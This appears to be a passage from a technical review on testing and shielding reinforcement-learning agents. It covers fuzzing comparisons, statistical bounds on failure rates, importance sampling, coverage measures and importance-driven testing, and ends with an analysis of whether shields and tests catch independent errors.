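The method that found the most crashes did not find the most varied ones. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes in two ways, by the test's starting situation and by the agent's subsequent behaviour. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into only 2.0 behaviour groups on average. Random testing found about half as many crashes, but they fell into 6.2 groups, and those found by the generative method fell into 10.4.

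No method was best on every measure of variety. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes covered the most groups of starting situations, 8.0 on average, but only 2.0 groups of behaviour, so very different situations can lead to the same kind of fall. Crashes found by quality-diversity search covered only 2.0 groups of situations but 16.4 groups of behaviour, so similar situations can also lead to different kinds of fall.

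MDPFuzz is a good choice for a developer who wants to show quickly that an agent is unsafe, because one crash is enough. For building monitors or repairing the agent, a few different crashes may be more useful than hundreds of near-identical ones.

The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting situations. Kang and colleagues conclude that testers should combine several methods, for example MDPFuzz for speed and quality-diversity search for variety. The differences in behaviour support this conclusion better than the low overlap in starting situations does. A test in CARLA consists of 66 numbers, so even two runs of the same method would seldom arrive at the same situation.

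### Agents that seldom fail

Reward is a poor guide to finding failures when an agent performs well almost everywhere. In Cart-Pole, for instance, every episode in which the pole stays up to the end earns the same reward, however close the agent came to failing. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) proposes using human knowledge of the task instead. A tester can often say which situations should be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting or a spacecraft that starts with a strong push to one side.

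Prior Random Testing starts with the situations expected to be hardest and otherwise spreads its tests as evenly as possible. Suppose each test is a number between 0 and 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test would be at or near 1, which is 0.3 away from the closest earlier test, and the one after that would be near 0.5. This rule favours the edges of the range, where the hardest situations often lie. If they lie in the middle, the tester can rearrange the range so that the method starts there.

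Lin and colleagues trained agents that failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. They then measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 656 |
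| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,789 |

In Cart-Pole, where reward gave no guidance, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. In Mountain Car, the situations around the failures also earned low rewards, so following low rewards led MDPFuzz directly to the failures. The human guess was less accurate there, because Lin and colleagues expected the car to have most trouble starting from rest at the bottom of the valley, but the failures lay some way to the right.

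The comparison counts only the first failure, which favours the paper's method over searches that need time to learn from earlier results. The method's lead over quality-diversity search with the humanoid could also be due to chance, because those results varied widely between runs.

Lin and colleagues then looked at where agents trained with several different algorithms fail. In each of the three simpler tasks, agents often failed in the same hard situations whichever algorithm had trained them. Knowledge of the task can therefore help a tester who has never seen the agent. But there were also isolated failures in situations that did not seem difficult. Prior Random Testing found some of these by spreading its tests evenly, though much less efficiently.

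## What a passed test shows

A passed test proves only that the agent did not fail that time, whereas a failed test proves that it can fail. A developer may finish testing with thousands of passes and no failures, and then has to decide how much to trust those results.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, and each situation comes up as often in the tests as it will in operation. If the agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 0.05:

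$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By an approximation statisticians call the rule of three, a failure rate of almost 3 per cent is still plausible after 100 clean runs. Bounding the failure rate at 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million.

The rule is useful wherever people interpret an absence of bad events. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug developers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of AI agents, uses it to plan experiments. Claiming that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1 per cent of runs requires a few hundred runs in each test condition.

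On the wet floor, the shielded robot falls with probability 0.002 per episode, 20 times the 0.0001 that the shield's model predicts. It still has a probability of $0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$ of completing 100 random episodes without falling. The tester would then have an upper bound of 0.03 on the probability of a fall per episode, which is correct but far too loose to reveal the model's error. Supporting the model's figure would take about 30,000 episodes without a fall, and on the wet floor the robot would fall about 60 times in that many episodes.

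If $k$ of the $n$ runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the upper bound as the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

With no failures, this is the same equation as before. One failure in 100 runs raises the bound from 3 to 4.7 per cent. The simpler formula in many textbooks assumes a bell curve and is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures, it gives a margin of error of zero.

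*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test for companies that buy a trained policy and can see only which actions it chooses. The buyer sets a maximum failure rate and accepts the policy if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than that maximum. An episode counts as a failure if the agent exceeds its safety limit or does not complete its task, so a robot that never left Start would fail.

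### What the bound assumes

The runs have to be independent, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each episode and draw a new starting state and new random noise. A hundred runs with the same random seed would count as a single run.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. CORE-RL adds different amounts of noise to the agent's observations and actions, and computes a separate bound for each combination. The buyer may use the agent only under the combinations with an acceptable bound. If a tester tested only on dry floors, running more episodes would tighten the bound but would not make it any more relevant to wet floors.

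A passed test is weaker evidence of safety when a developer tests many policies and keeps one that passes. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 2.95 per cent of runs. Each has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 64 per cent. The developer should therefore test the chosen policy again in new runs. A repaired agent also needs new tests, because an agent trained on the situations it failed may handle those and still fail in similar ones.

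Even a valid bound limits only how often the agent fails. The agent may still fail on particular inputs, and researchers have proved that such inputs exist for some policies that had no collisions in trials.

Random testing soon becomes impractical when disasters are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker that decides the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car must therefore crash less than once in 100 million miles to be worth deploying. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

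### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Search methods find failures sooner because they concentrate on situations where the agent is likely to fail. The failure rate in their tests therefore should not be used as an estimate of how often the agent fails in operation. For example, the careful robot falls in 20% of tests that start on the wet ledge, but in only 0.2% of ordinary episodes.

The share of failures also depends on the search method. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, it ranged from 1.0 to 5.6 per cent for the same two-legged robot. Even the share for random testing applies only to the random terrain the researchers chose.

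A search for failures that finds none does not give an upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three assumes that tests are drawn at random from normal operation, but a search may miss the situations in which the system fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of those situations.

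### Correcting for the choice of tests

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate. It gives each result a weight that corrects for how often the tester chose that situation. If $x_i$ is the situation in test $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

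where $p_X(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in operation and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests.

On the wet floor, a disturbance pushes the shielded robot onto the ledge in 1 per cent of episodes. Suppose the tester makes this happen in half of 100 tests. Each fall then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. About 10 of the 50 tests on the ledge end in a fall, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.002, which matches the true rate. The estimate would typically vary by about 0.0006 in either direction by chance. Ordinary testing would need roughly 5,500 episodes to be as precise.

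The tests without a disturbance are meant to catch falls in the corridor that the tester did not expect. Starting every test on the ledge and multiplying the result by 0.01 would be even more efficient, but it would miss those falls.

The weights are accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate them are accurate. If disturbances really occur in 5 per cent of episodes, the estimate is too low by a factor of five. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) acknowledges that testers usually cannot observe the natural distribution of situations directly, and uses an estimate based on surrogate models instead.

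### Learning where the agent fails

Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, used importance sampling for agents whose dangerous situations were not known in advance. They trained a neural network to predict $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails from starting situation $x$. They proved that the most precise estimate comes from choosing situations with probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{f(x)}\; p_X(x)$$

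The tester draws an ordinary situation, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again. This takes little time because the agent runs only in the situations the tester keeps.

The predictor was hard to train because failures were rare. One of the researchers' agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, the final agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, so it would have produced hardly any failures to learn from. The researchers instead trained the predictor on records from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. This works if the earlier versions fail in similar situations to the final one. The predicted probabilities can be far too high, as long as the predictor ranks the situations correctly.

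They tested two tasks, the humanoid and a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls. For the typical agent, the results were:

| Task | Episodes to find one failure, random | Episodes to find one failure, with predictor | Episodes to estimate the rate, random | Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

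An estimate was successful if it fell within a factor of three of the true rate, and the last two columns give the episodes needed for 95 per cent of estimates to succeed. The predictor reduced the episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in driving and about 3,100 for the humanoid, but it reduced those needed for an estimate by factors of only 14 and 34. The reductions were smaller for estimates because they have to cover every kind of failure, including those in situations that looked fairly safe, whereas a tester looking for one failure can concentrate on the worst situations.

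Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. In random testing, 36 never failed, so they had no basis for choosing among those agents. They then used the predictor and selected an agent more than three times as reliable.

The main danger of this method is that the predictor may rate a risky situation as safe. The tester then rarely tries that situation and, with a limited number of tests, will often underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues argue that training on weaker agents usually makes the predictor too pessimistic, which is the safer error. They also suggest running ordinary random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Xu and colleagues later found that many recorded failures no longer occur with the finished agent, which is a reason for caution about old training records. In the humanoid task, one of Uesato and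 colleagues' agents succeeded in every recorded situation where it had failed during training, although it could still fall in others.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Random testing would need about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred. The method gives every situation some chance of selection, so a poor prediction cannot exclude any of them. It can choose how a run starts and also steer it at each step. With steering at each step, the run's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps, so when runs are long, a few with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

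An importance-sampling estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The work on viable initial sets therefore proposes an estimator whose statistical guarantee holds for a finite number of samples, as the Clopper–Pearson bound does for ordinary runs.

### Counting what the tests covered

Another way to judge a clean record is by how much the tests covered. For ordinary software, testers often measure the share of the program's lines that ran at least once. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code.

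*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test. The paper's experiments suggested that neuron coverage measured the thoroughness of a test set much better than code coverage did. Stricter versions followed, including one, described in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), that divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reached.

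Neuron coverage is weak evidence of whether an agent behaves well. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports that Trujillo and others compared coverage with reward for two agents in Mountain Car and could not link high coverage to high reward. The study was small and did not measure safety. A more basic objection is that the same neuron can be active in both safe and dangerous decisions.

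Other measures count what happened in the environment. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several for reinforcement learning. Some divide the range of possible states into equal sections and count how many the tests visited. Others check whether the tests reached the edges of the range. Another is the share of all state-action pairs that occurred in a test.

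For the ledge robot, a tester could reach 100 per cent on this last measure with four short tests, one for each action in each state. On the dry floor, the probability that both ledge actions end safely is 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89. The tester would therefore probably see complete coverage and no falls, even though moving fast on the ledge fails one time in ten. If the tester skipped that action, coverage would still be 75 per cent. The measure gives every state-action pair equal weight and counts a pair as covered after one visit.

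Experiments with fuzzing also give little support to coverage. In the replication of MDPFuzz by Mazouni and colleagues, the version that ignored coverage found 175 per cent more failures in an aircraft task and 33 per cent more in CARLA. None of the 20 combinations of settings they tried for the coverage model made it worthwhile. Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results of SeqDivFuzz partly to its reliance on state coverage. These experiments used coverage to choose tests, not to judge a finished set. Still, if tests that reach new states are no more likely to reveal failures, having reached many states is weak evidence that few failures remain.

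*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* proposes boundary states as a better basis for deciding when testing is sufficient. A suite that covers them at least tests the agent where its choices matter. But the search looks for boundary states along only one route, so a suite can cover all the ones it finds and still miss dangers elsewhere.

### Importance-driven testing

With an environment model, a tester can count states and also work out what the tests already prove about untested states. Pranger and colleagues do this with importance-driven testing, which needs an MDP, a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, and a required probability of staying safe, $\delta$.

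A sample here means looking up which action the policy chooses in one state. The agent doesn't have to run, because the model supplies the consequences. At any point in the process, the tester has sampled some states but not others, so many policies would be consistent with the results so far. For each state $s$, the method calculates two probabilities of staying safe for the next $n$ steps:

- The optimistic estimate, $e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,n)$, assumes the safest possible choice in every state that the tester has not sampled.
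- The pessimistic estimate, $e_{\mathrm{pes}}(s,n)$, assumes the most dangerous one.

The policy's true value lies between the two estimates. If the pessimistic estimate is at least $\delta$, the policy is safe from that state whatever it does in the unsampled ones. If the optimistic estimate is below $\delta$, the policy is unsafe from that state, because even the best choices in the unsampled states would not raise its value to $\delta$. Otherwise, the state remains undecided.

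To choose the next samples, the method ranks the states by how much one decision could change the outcome. The optimistic estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a,n) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s',n-1)$$

and the rank of the state is the largest difference between two of its actions:

$$\mathrm{rank}(s,n) = \max_{a,a'} \big( e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a,n) - e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a',n) \big)$$

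The method samples the policy in the highest-ranked states, restricts the MDP by deleting the actions that the policy did not choose there, and then recalculates the estimates and the ranking. Each restriction leaves fewer possible policies, so the optimistic estimates cannot rise and the pessimistic ones cannot fall. Once every state has only one action left, the two estimates are equal, so the process always ends. It usually stops much earlier, when the estimates are close enough in every state or the tester has used up a fixed budget.

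### Two samples for the ledge robot

Suppose the robot on the dry floor must stay safe with probability 0.95. Its policy takes the corridor and moves fast on the ledge, but the tester does not know this yet.

| Samples so far | Ledge: pessimistic to optimistic | Start: pessimistic to optimistic | Rank of ledge | Rank of Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.9 to 0.9999 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
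| ledge: fast | 0.9 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.999 | 0 | 0.099 |
| ledge: fast, Start: corridor | 0.9 to 0.9 | 0.999 to 0.999 | 0 | 0 |

At first, both states are undecided, and the ledge ranks higher.

The first sample shows that the robot moves fast on the ledge, so the ledge is unsafe, since 0.9 is below 0.95. This also makes the decision at Start ten times as important, because a robot that takes the shortcut is now known to move fast on the ledge. The second sample shows that the robot takes the corridor, so Start is safe. The goal was classified as safe and the fall as unsafe from the beginning, so every state is now classified after two samples.

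If the first sample had been "careful", the method would have needed only that one. The ledge would have been safe with probability 0.99, and Start would have been safe with probability at least 0.99 whichever way the robot went. The method would have proved Start safe without looking up what the policy does at Start.

By comparison, a tester using random runs from Start would need at least 59 runs without a fall to show a safety of 0.95 with 95 per cent confidence. Importance-driven testing gives proof instead, but the proof applies only to the model.

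### From a small grid to two million states

In the grid world with slippery tiles and lava, where the agent had to avoid the lava with certainty, the method classified all 196 states using 33 samples over five rounds. It classified 51 states as unsafe for a policy that had always started training from the same place. A second policy, which had started from random places, passed after one round in every state where safety was possible. Training from varied starting points plausibly explains the difference, though two policies are not much evidence.

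The drone task had 25,517 states. The method took 500 samples in each round and determined whether every state was safe under each of the five policies. With the lightest wind, this took about four and a half minutes, compared with 30 when it sampled states in random order. With the strongest wind, it took 40 minutes, compared with 67. Random test runs also exposed the two unsafe policies, and the worse one failed an average of 1,120 tests. But a failed run does not show whether a better policy could have passed, and the passed runs did not prove any state safe.

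The largest test used the Atari game Skiing, in which the player must avoid trees and poles. Its model had about 2.2 million states, and sampling every important one would have taken a lot of computation. The researchers therefore grouped similar high-ranking states into clusters and ran the agent from a random 20 per cent of the states in each. They marked a whole cluster as unsafe if any of these runs ended in a collision, and as safe otherwise.

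Clusters of about 25 states reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Larger clusters saved fewer tests because each failure counted against more states, and the method had to do more testing around them. According to the results, the agent avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

Clustering removes the guarantee of completeness. If the tester tries five states from a cluster of 25 that contains one unsafe state, it has a 0.8 probability of missing that state and marking the whole cluster as safe. A cluster marked as unsafe can also contain many safe states. The verdicts for Skiing are therefore good evidence about the agent, but not proofs like those for the grid and the drone.

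### The same numbers as a shield

The optimistic estimate for an action is 1 minus the risk that a probabilistic shield calculates for it over the same number of steps. Pranger and colleagues computed their estimates with Tempest, a program for building shields.

Importance-driven testing therefore depends on the model just as a shield does. Suppose a robot takes the shortcut and moves carefully, and the model describes a dry floor. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits both actions. Importance-driven testing with a required safety of 0.95 samples the robot's action at the ledge, finds "careful", and declares both states safe with a probability of at least 0.99. If the floor is wet, the robot falls in one episode out of five. Both results rely on the same wrong probability from the model, so their agreement is no evidence that it is right. Fourteen ordinary runs on a wet floor would have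 about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the error.

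## Whether the two methods are complementary

When a shield and a set of tests both indicate that an agent is safe, they may both be right, or they may both rely on the same mistake. How much a developer gains from using both methods depends on which faults each can handle.

| Fault | Can a shield prevent the harm? | Can testing reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe choice by the policy | Yes, if its model classes the action correctly and a safe action exists | Yes, if a test includes a situation where the policy makes that choice |
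| Wrong environment model | No | Yes, if the test environment differs from the model where the model is wrong |
| Wrong specification | No | Only if the oracle does not contain the same mistake |
| Perception error | Only if its model allows for such errors | Yes, if the tests include real sensors or realistic errors |
| Poor task performance | No | Yes, if the tester has a standard for comparison |
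| Over-cautious shield | No, the shield is the cause | Yes, if the tests include the shield and measure performance |
| Programming error in the shield | No | Yes, if the tests run the faulty part of the shield |
| Change after deployment | Yes, as long as its model still fits | Only if testers foresaw the change or test again afterwards |

A developer needs more than testing. Testing can reveal every fault in the table, but only in the situations the tester tries, and someone still has to repair the fault. A shield deals with fewer faults, but it blocks an unsafe choice in every situation that its model describes correctly, including those that no tester thought of.

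### Faults that a shield cannot correct

Suppose a programmer swaps two entries in the ledge robot's shield, so that it blocks careful movement and permits fast movement. The proof that the algorithm is correct still holds, but the program no longer follows the algorithm. Tests of the policy alone would not run the faulty code. One test of the shielded robot on the ledge would expose the error if the tester recorded the robot's action, because a correct shield never lets the robot move fast there.

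A tester who counts only accidents would miss an over-cautious shield, because it causes none. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares shields for several agents that must reach targets without colliding. With one shield, trained agents reached many targets and had no collisions. Another restricted movement so severely that trained agents did only slightly better than agents choosing actions at random under the same shield. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a shield can also become too cautious after deployment if the environment stops behaving as the specification assumes.

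To judge an agent's performance, the tester needs something to compare it with. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to produce action sequences that earned high rewards in *Super Mario Bros.* They let each agent take over partway through a sequence and compared its reward with what the rest of the sequence would have earned. When the agents took over early, only the agent with the smallest action set beat the sequences, and only after 80,000 training episodes. No agent trained for 20,000 episodes came close.

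Perception errors are a partial exception, because a designer can build a shield to account for them. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) takes a set of states that the agent might be in, instead of a single state, and looks up which actions to permit for that set. The shield's size grows exponentially with the number of classes the perception system can distinguish, and ten classes give 1,023 possible sets.

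### The argument for using both

The argument that shields and tests complement each other has four steps:

1. A shield guarantees safety only within its model.
2. Testing can expose failures outside that model but cannot prove that there are none.
3. The two methods therefore miss different failures.
4. Together, they leave less risk than either does alone.

Zolfagharian (2024) defends part of this argument in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, which describes the testing tool STARLA and the runtime monitor SMARLA as complementary. No testing method is guaranteed to find every violation, so the thesis recommends monitoring the agent during operation as well. However, SMARLA only predicts violations and leaves the response to engineers. The thesis contrasts it with shields, which may force an agent to depart from its best policy. The thesis also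 evaluates STARLA and SMARLA in separate experiments, so its results do not show how much risk remains when a developer uses both.

Tappler and colleagues present testing more as an alternative to enforcement than as a complement. They note that enforcement typically requires a complete and faithful model, which is often unavailable, while their method only has to sample the environment. Könighofer and colleagues write that formal enforcement aims for strict guarantees, whereas testing and many AI safety techniques can often reveal failures but cannot show that there are none. They also warn that simplified models can make a system too cautious, and that in complex applications the models can be wrong.

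These contrasts support the first two steps, but they do not show that the methods miss different failures in practice or that using both leaves less risk than using one alone.

### How far the model reaches

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) formally defines an environment as "compatible" with a shield if, among other conditions, its states and actions correspond to those in the shield's model and its sensor noise follows the assumed distribution. The shield gives no guarantee in an environment that isn't compatible.

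A shield can learn a better model during operation, as the one by Brorholt and colleagues does. Its guarantee can then extend to new conditions, but it still has limits because the agent must first gather experience of those conditions. This resembles testing, except that the agent may be facing real dangers at the time.

A shield's model also doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers robots whose policies become unsafe when they move from a simulator to the real world. Its shield replaces any action it cannot verify as safe with one from a proven safety controller. The shield works if the model behind that controller is accurate, even if the simulator used to train the policy was wrong in many ways. This is a good reason to expect a shield to catch some failures that tests in the simulator missed.

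### Tests that share the shield's assumptions

A developer can generate the shield's model from the training simulator, as Pranger and Könighofer did for their grid worlds. If the simulator represents a real building but leaves out wet floors, the policy, the shield and the tests will all share that omission.

Tests in that simulator could still reveal a programming error in the shield, or a trap more steps ahead than the shield checks. To check the assumption about floors, the tester would need evidence from outside the simulator, such as trials in the building or records of past accidents. Changing the floor's friction in the simulator would also help, but only if the tester suspected that friction mattered.

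*Mosaic* (2023), a framework for physical systems with AI controllers, uses one model for both runtime enforcement and offline testing. It builds a simplified MDP from recorded data. During operation, a monitor uses this MDP to predict danger and switch to a safety controller. Before deployment, the same MDP guides a search for failures. Sharing the model saves work, but both the monitor and the search may miss a danger that the model omits.

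The importance-driven testing of Pranger and colleagues proves that failures are absent, though only within its model, which contradicts the second step of the argument. A tester can prove a policy safe in a model or look for failures that the model leaves out, but cannot do both with one test result. The argument for complementarity is about testing that looks for failures outside the model.

### A mistake in the specification

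If the specification is wrong, a shield will enforce the wrong behaviour, and a test oracle based on the same specification will pass it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an aircraft monitor that behaved exactly as specified and still put the aircraft in danger.

In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft had a monitor to detect failures in its data connections, and the monitor's designers had assumed that any reported roll rate above 40 degrees per second was faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor registered a failure that hadn't happened and triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments. A test of whether the monitor reacted to roll rates above 40 degrees per second would have passed.

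To fix this, the oracle should check for the harm itself instead of copying the shield's rule. For the racing car whose shield limited its time off the road, the oracle should check whether the car spins. Testing could then reveal that the car sometimes spins without breaking the rule.

Littlewood and Rushby make a similar recommendation for monitors. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The warning computer ignored a separate low-fuel detector unless both fuel-control computers had failed, and one of these was still giving correct commands, although they never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, because this relates more directly to the aircraft's safety and could have given an early warning.

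Taking the test oracle from a different source than the shield makes a shared mistake less likely, but the same people may still write both. If nobody realises that an outcome is harmful, neither the shield nor the tests will address it.

### Whether one method makes the other unnecessary

With a perfect shield, developers would still need to test a policy's performance, but not whether it makes unsafe choices. It is hard to know that a shield is perfect, however, because the proof of its correctness assumes that the model of the environment is accurate. Tests of the shielded agent in realistic conditions can provide evidence for that assumption.

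The opposite objection is that a policy with an excellent test record does not need a shield. This is correct in one case, when a model-based test proves that the policy is certain to stay safe forever. Within that model, a shield computed from it would never have to intervene, and neither the test nor the shield would guarantee safety outside the model.

Ordinary tests don't justify the same conclusion. Even after 300 runs without a failure, a failure rate of 1 per cent is plausible, and a shield could block many of the remaining unsafe choices. The policy may also change after testing. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that an agent that keeps exploring after training may still violate safety. Tests of the earlier policy are then weak evidence of what the agent will try next.

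Researchers differ on whether to keep a shield after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* says that a developer may discard it once the agent has learned the best policy, but recommends keeping it if that policy has no safety guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues are stricter, because the guarantee lasts only while the shield is in use. Their position is safer for a neural network that a developer has tested but not verified.

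Littlewood and Rushby write that a monitor is redundant if the argument for a system's safety is sound, but that engineers add one in case the argument is flawed.

### When errors coincide

How much the combination helps depends on whether errors coincide. Suppose a policy makes an unsafe choice in 1 per cent of situations, and the shield's model is wrong in 5 per cent, so that the shield would let an unsafe choice through. Harm requires both errors at once:

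$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{policy errs}) \times P(\text{model is wrong} \mid \text{policy errs})$$

When the policy errs in 1 per cent of situations and the shield's model is wrong in 5 per cent, the rate of harm depends on how often the two errors coincide. If they are independent, harm occurs in 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent, of situations. If the model is wrong wherever the policy errs, the shield prevents nothing and harm occurs in 1 per cent of situations.

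A partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose one situation in ten is unusual, for example because the floor is wet. The model is always right in ordinary situations and wrong in half of the unusual ones, so it is wrong in 5 per cent of all situations. Suppose also that half of the policy's errors occur in unusual situations, because the agent had little experience of them. If the errors are otherwise unrelated, the model is wrong in a quarter of the situations where the policy errs, and harm occurs in 0.25 per cent of all situations, which is five times the estimate for independent errors.

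| How the errors are related | Model is wrong when the policy errs | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 5% | 0.05% |
| Both more common in unusual situations | 25% | 0.25% |
| The model is wrong wherever the policy errs | 100% | 1% |

In the same example, testing can improve a policy without making the shielded agent safer. If tests cover only ordinary situations and the developer repairs every error they reveal, the policy's error rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Harm stays at 0.25 per cent because the shield was already catching all of those errors. Suppose instead that the tester concentrates on unusual situations and the developer repairs half of the errors there, with the repairs spread evenly over those situations. The policy's error rate falls only to 0.75 per cent, but harm falls to 0.125 per cent. Testing a shielded agent is therefore most useful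 in situations where the shield is likely to be wrong.

Monitors that learn from tests can have a similar weakness. Zolfagharian acknowledges that SMARLA cannot learn from what nobody has observed, so better testing improves monitoring. SMARLA groups similar states, which helps it recognise some new dangers, but it is less likely to predict kinds of failure that are missing from the test data.

### Evidence from independently written programs

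Software engineers have studied coinciding errors since the 1980s, when they hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this idea with 27 independently written versions. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed together on substantially more tests than would be expected if their failures were independent. According to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), other researchers replicated the result, although the share of common faults varied. The blog post also raises the possibility that a shared specification contributed to the result.

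Errors can coincide even when teams never communicate, because some situations are harder than others. If one program fails, the situation is probably a difficult one, and the other program is then more likely to fail too. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the probabilities that programs A and B fail in a given situation, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ their averages over all situations. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\, p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

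The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both programs. In the example with unusual situations, the covariance is 0.0025 − 0.0005 = 0.002, which accounts for most of the harm.

A policy is trained on rewards and a shield is computed from a model, so they should share fewer reasoning mistakes than two programs written for the same purpose. They may still share sensors, a simulator and a designer's idea of what can happen. Assuming that they fail independently would be unsafe without evidence, which is hard to obtain. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption for systems that must be extremely reliable.

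A second safeguard can still help. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Knight and Leveson's experiments also showed considerable average benefits from using several versions. But the experiments show that the benefit can't be calculated by multiplying two failure rates.

### When multiplication is valid

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities does work. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and engineers claimed only that it would fail at most once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

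Applied to an agent, the policy takes the place of the complex system and the shield that of the simple one. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the policy makes an unsafe choice in a random situation. Now let $p_B$ be the probability that the shield is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one flaw that could let an unsafe choice through. Harm is possible only if the policy errs and the shield is imperfect. A flaw is a permanent feature of the shield, so the policy's error in one particular situation does not make a flaw any more likely. Therefore

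$$P(\text{harm}) \le p_A\, p_B$$

With $p_A = 0.01$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the limit is again 0.05 per cent, but here it combines a 95 per cent chance that the shield prevents all harm with a 5 per cent chance that it has a flaw, in which case harm could occur in up to 1 per cent of situations. If a developer already knows that the model is wrong in some situations, the shield is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the limit is 1 per cent.

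This result is a good reason to combine two kinds of evidence. Testing can estimate how often the complex policy errs, while proof and careful review can support the claim that a simple shield is perfect. That claim is demanding because it covers the specification and the model as well as the program, and a single failure in a test refutes it. A probabilistic shield cannot be perfect in this sense, because it permits some risk by design.

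The calculation also needs an allowance for faults that affect both parts, such as a broken sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability $C$ that such a fault exists and assume, very cautiously, that the system would then always fail:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le C + (1-C)\, p_A\, p_B$$

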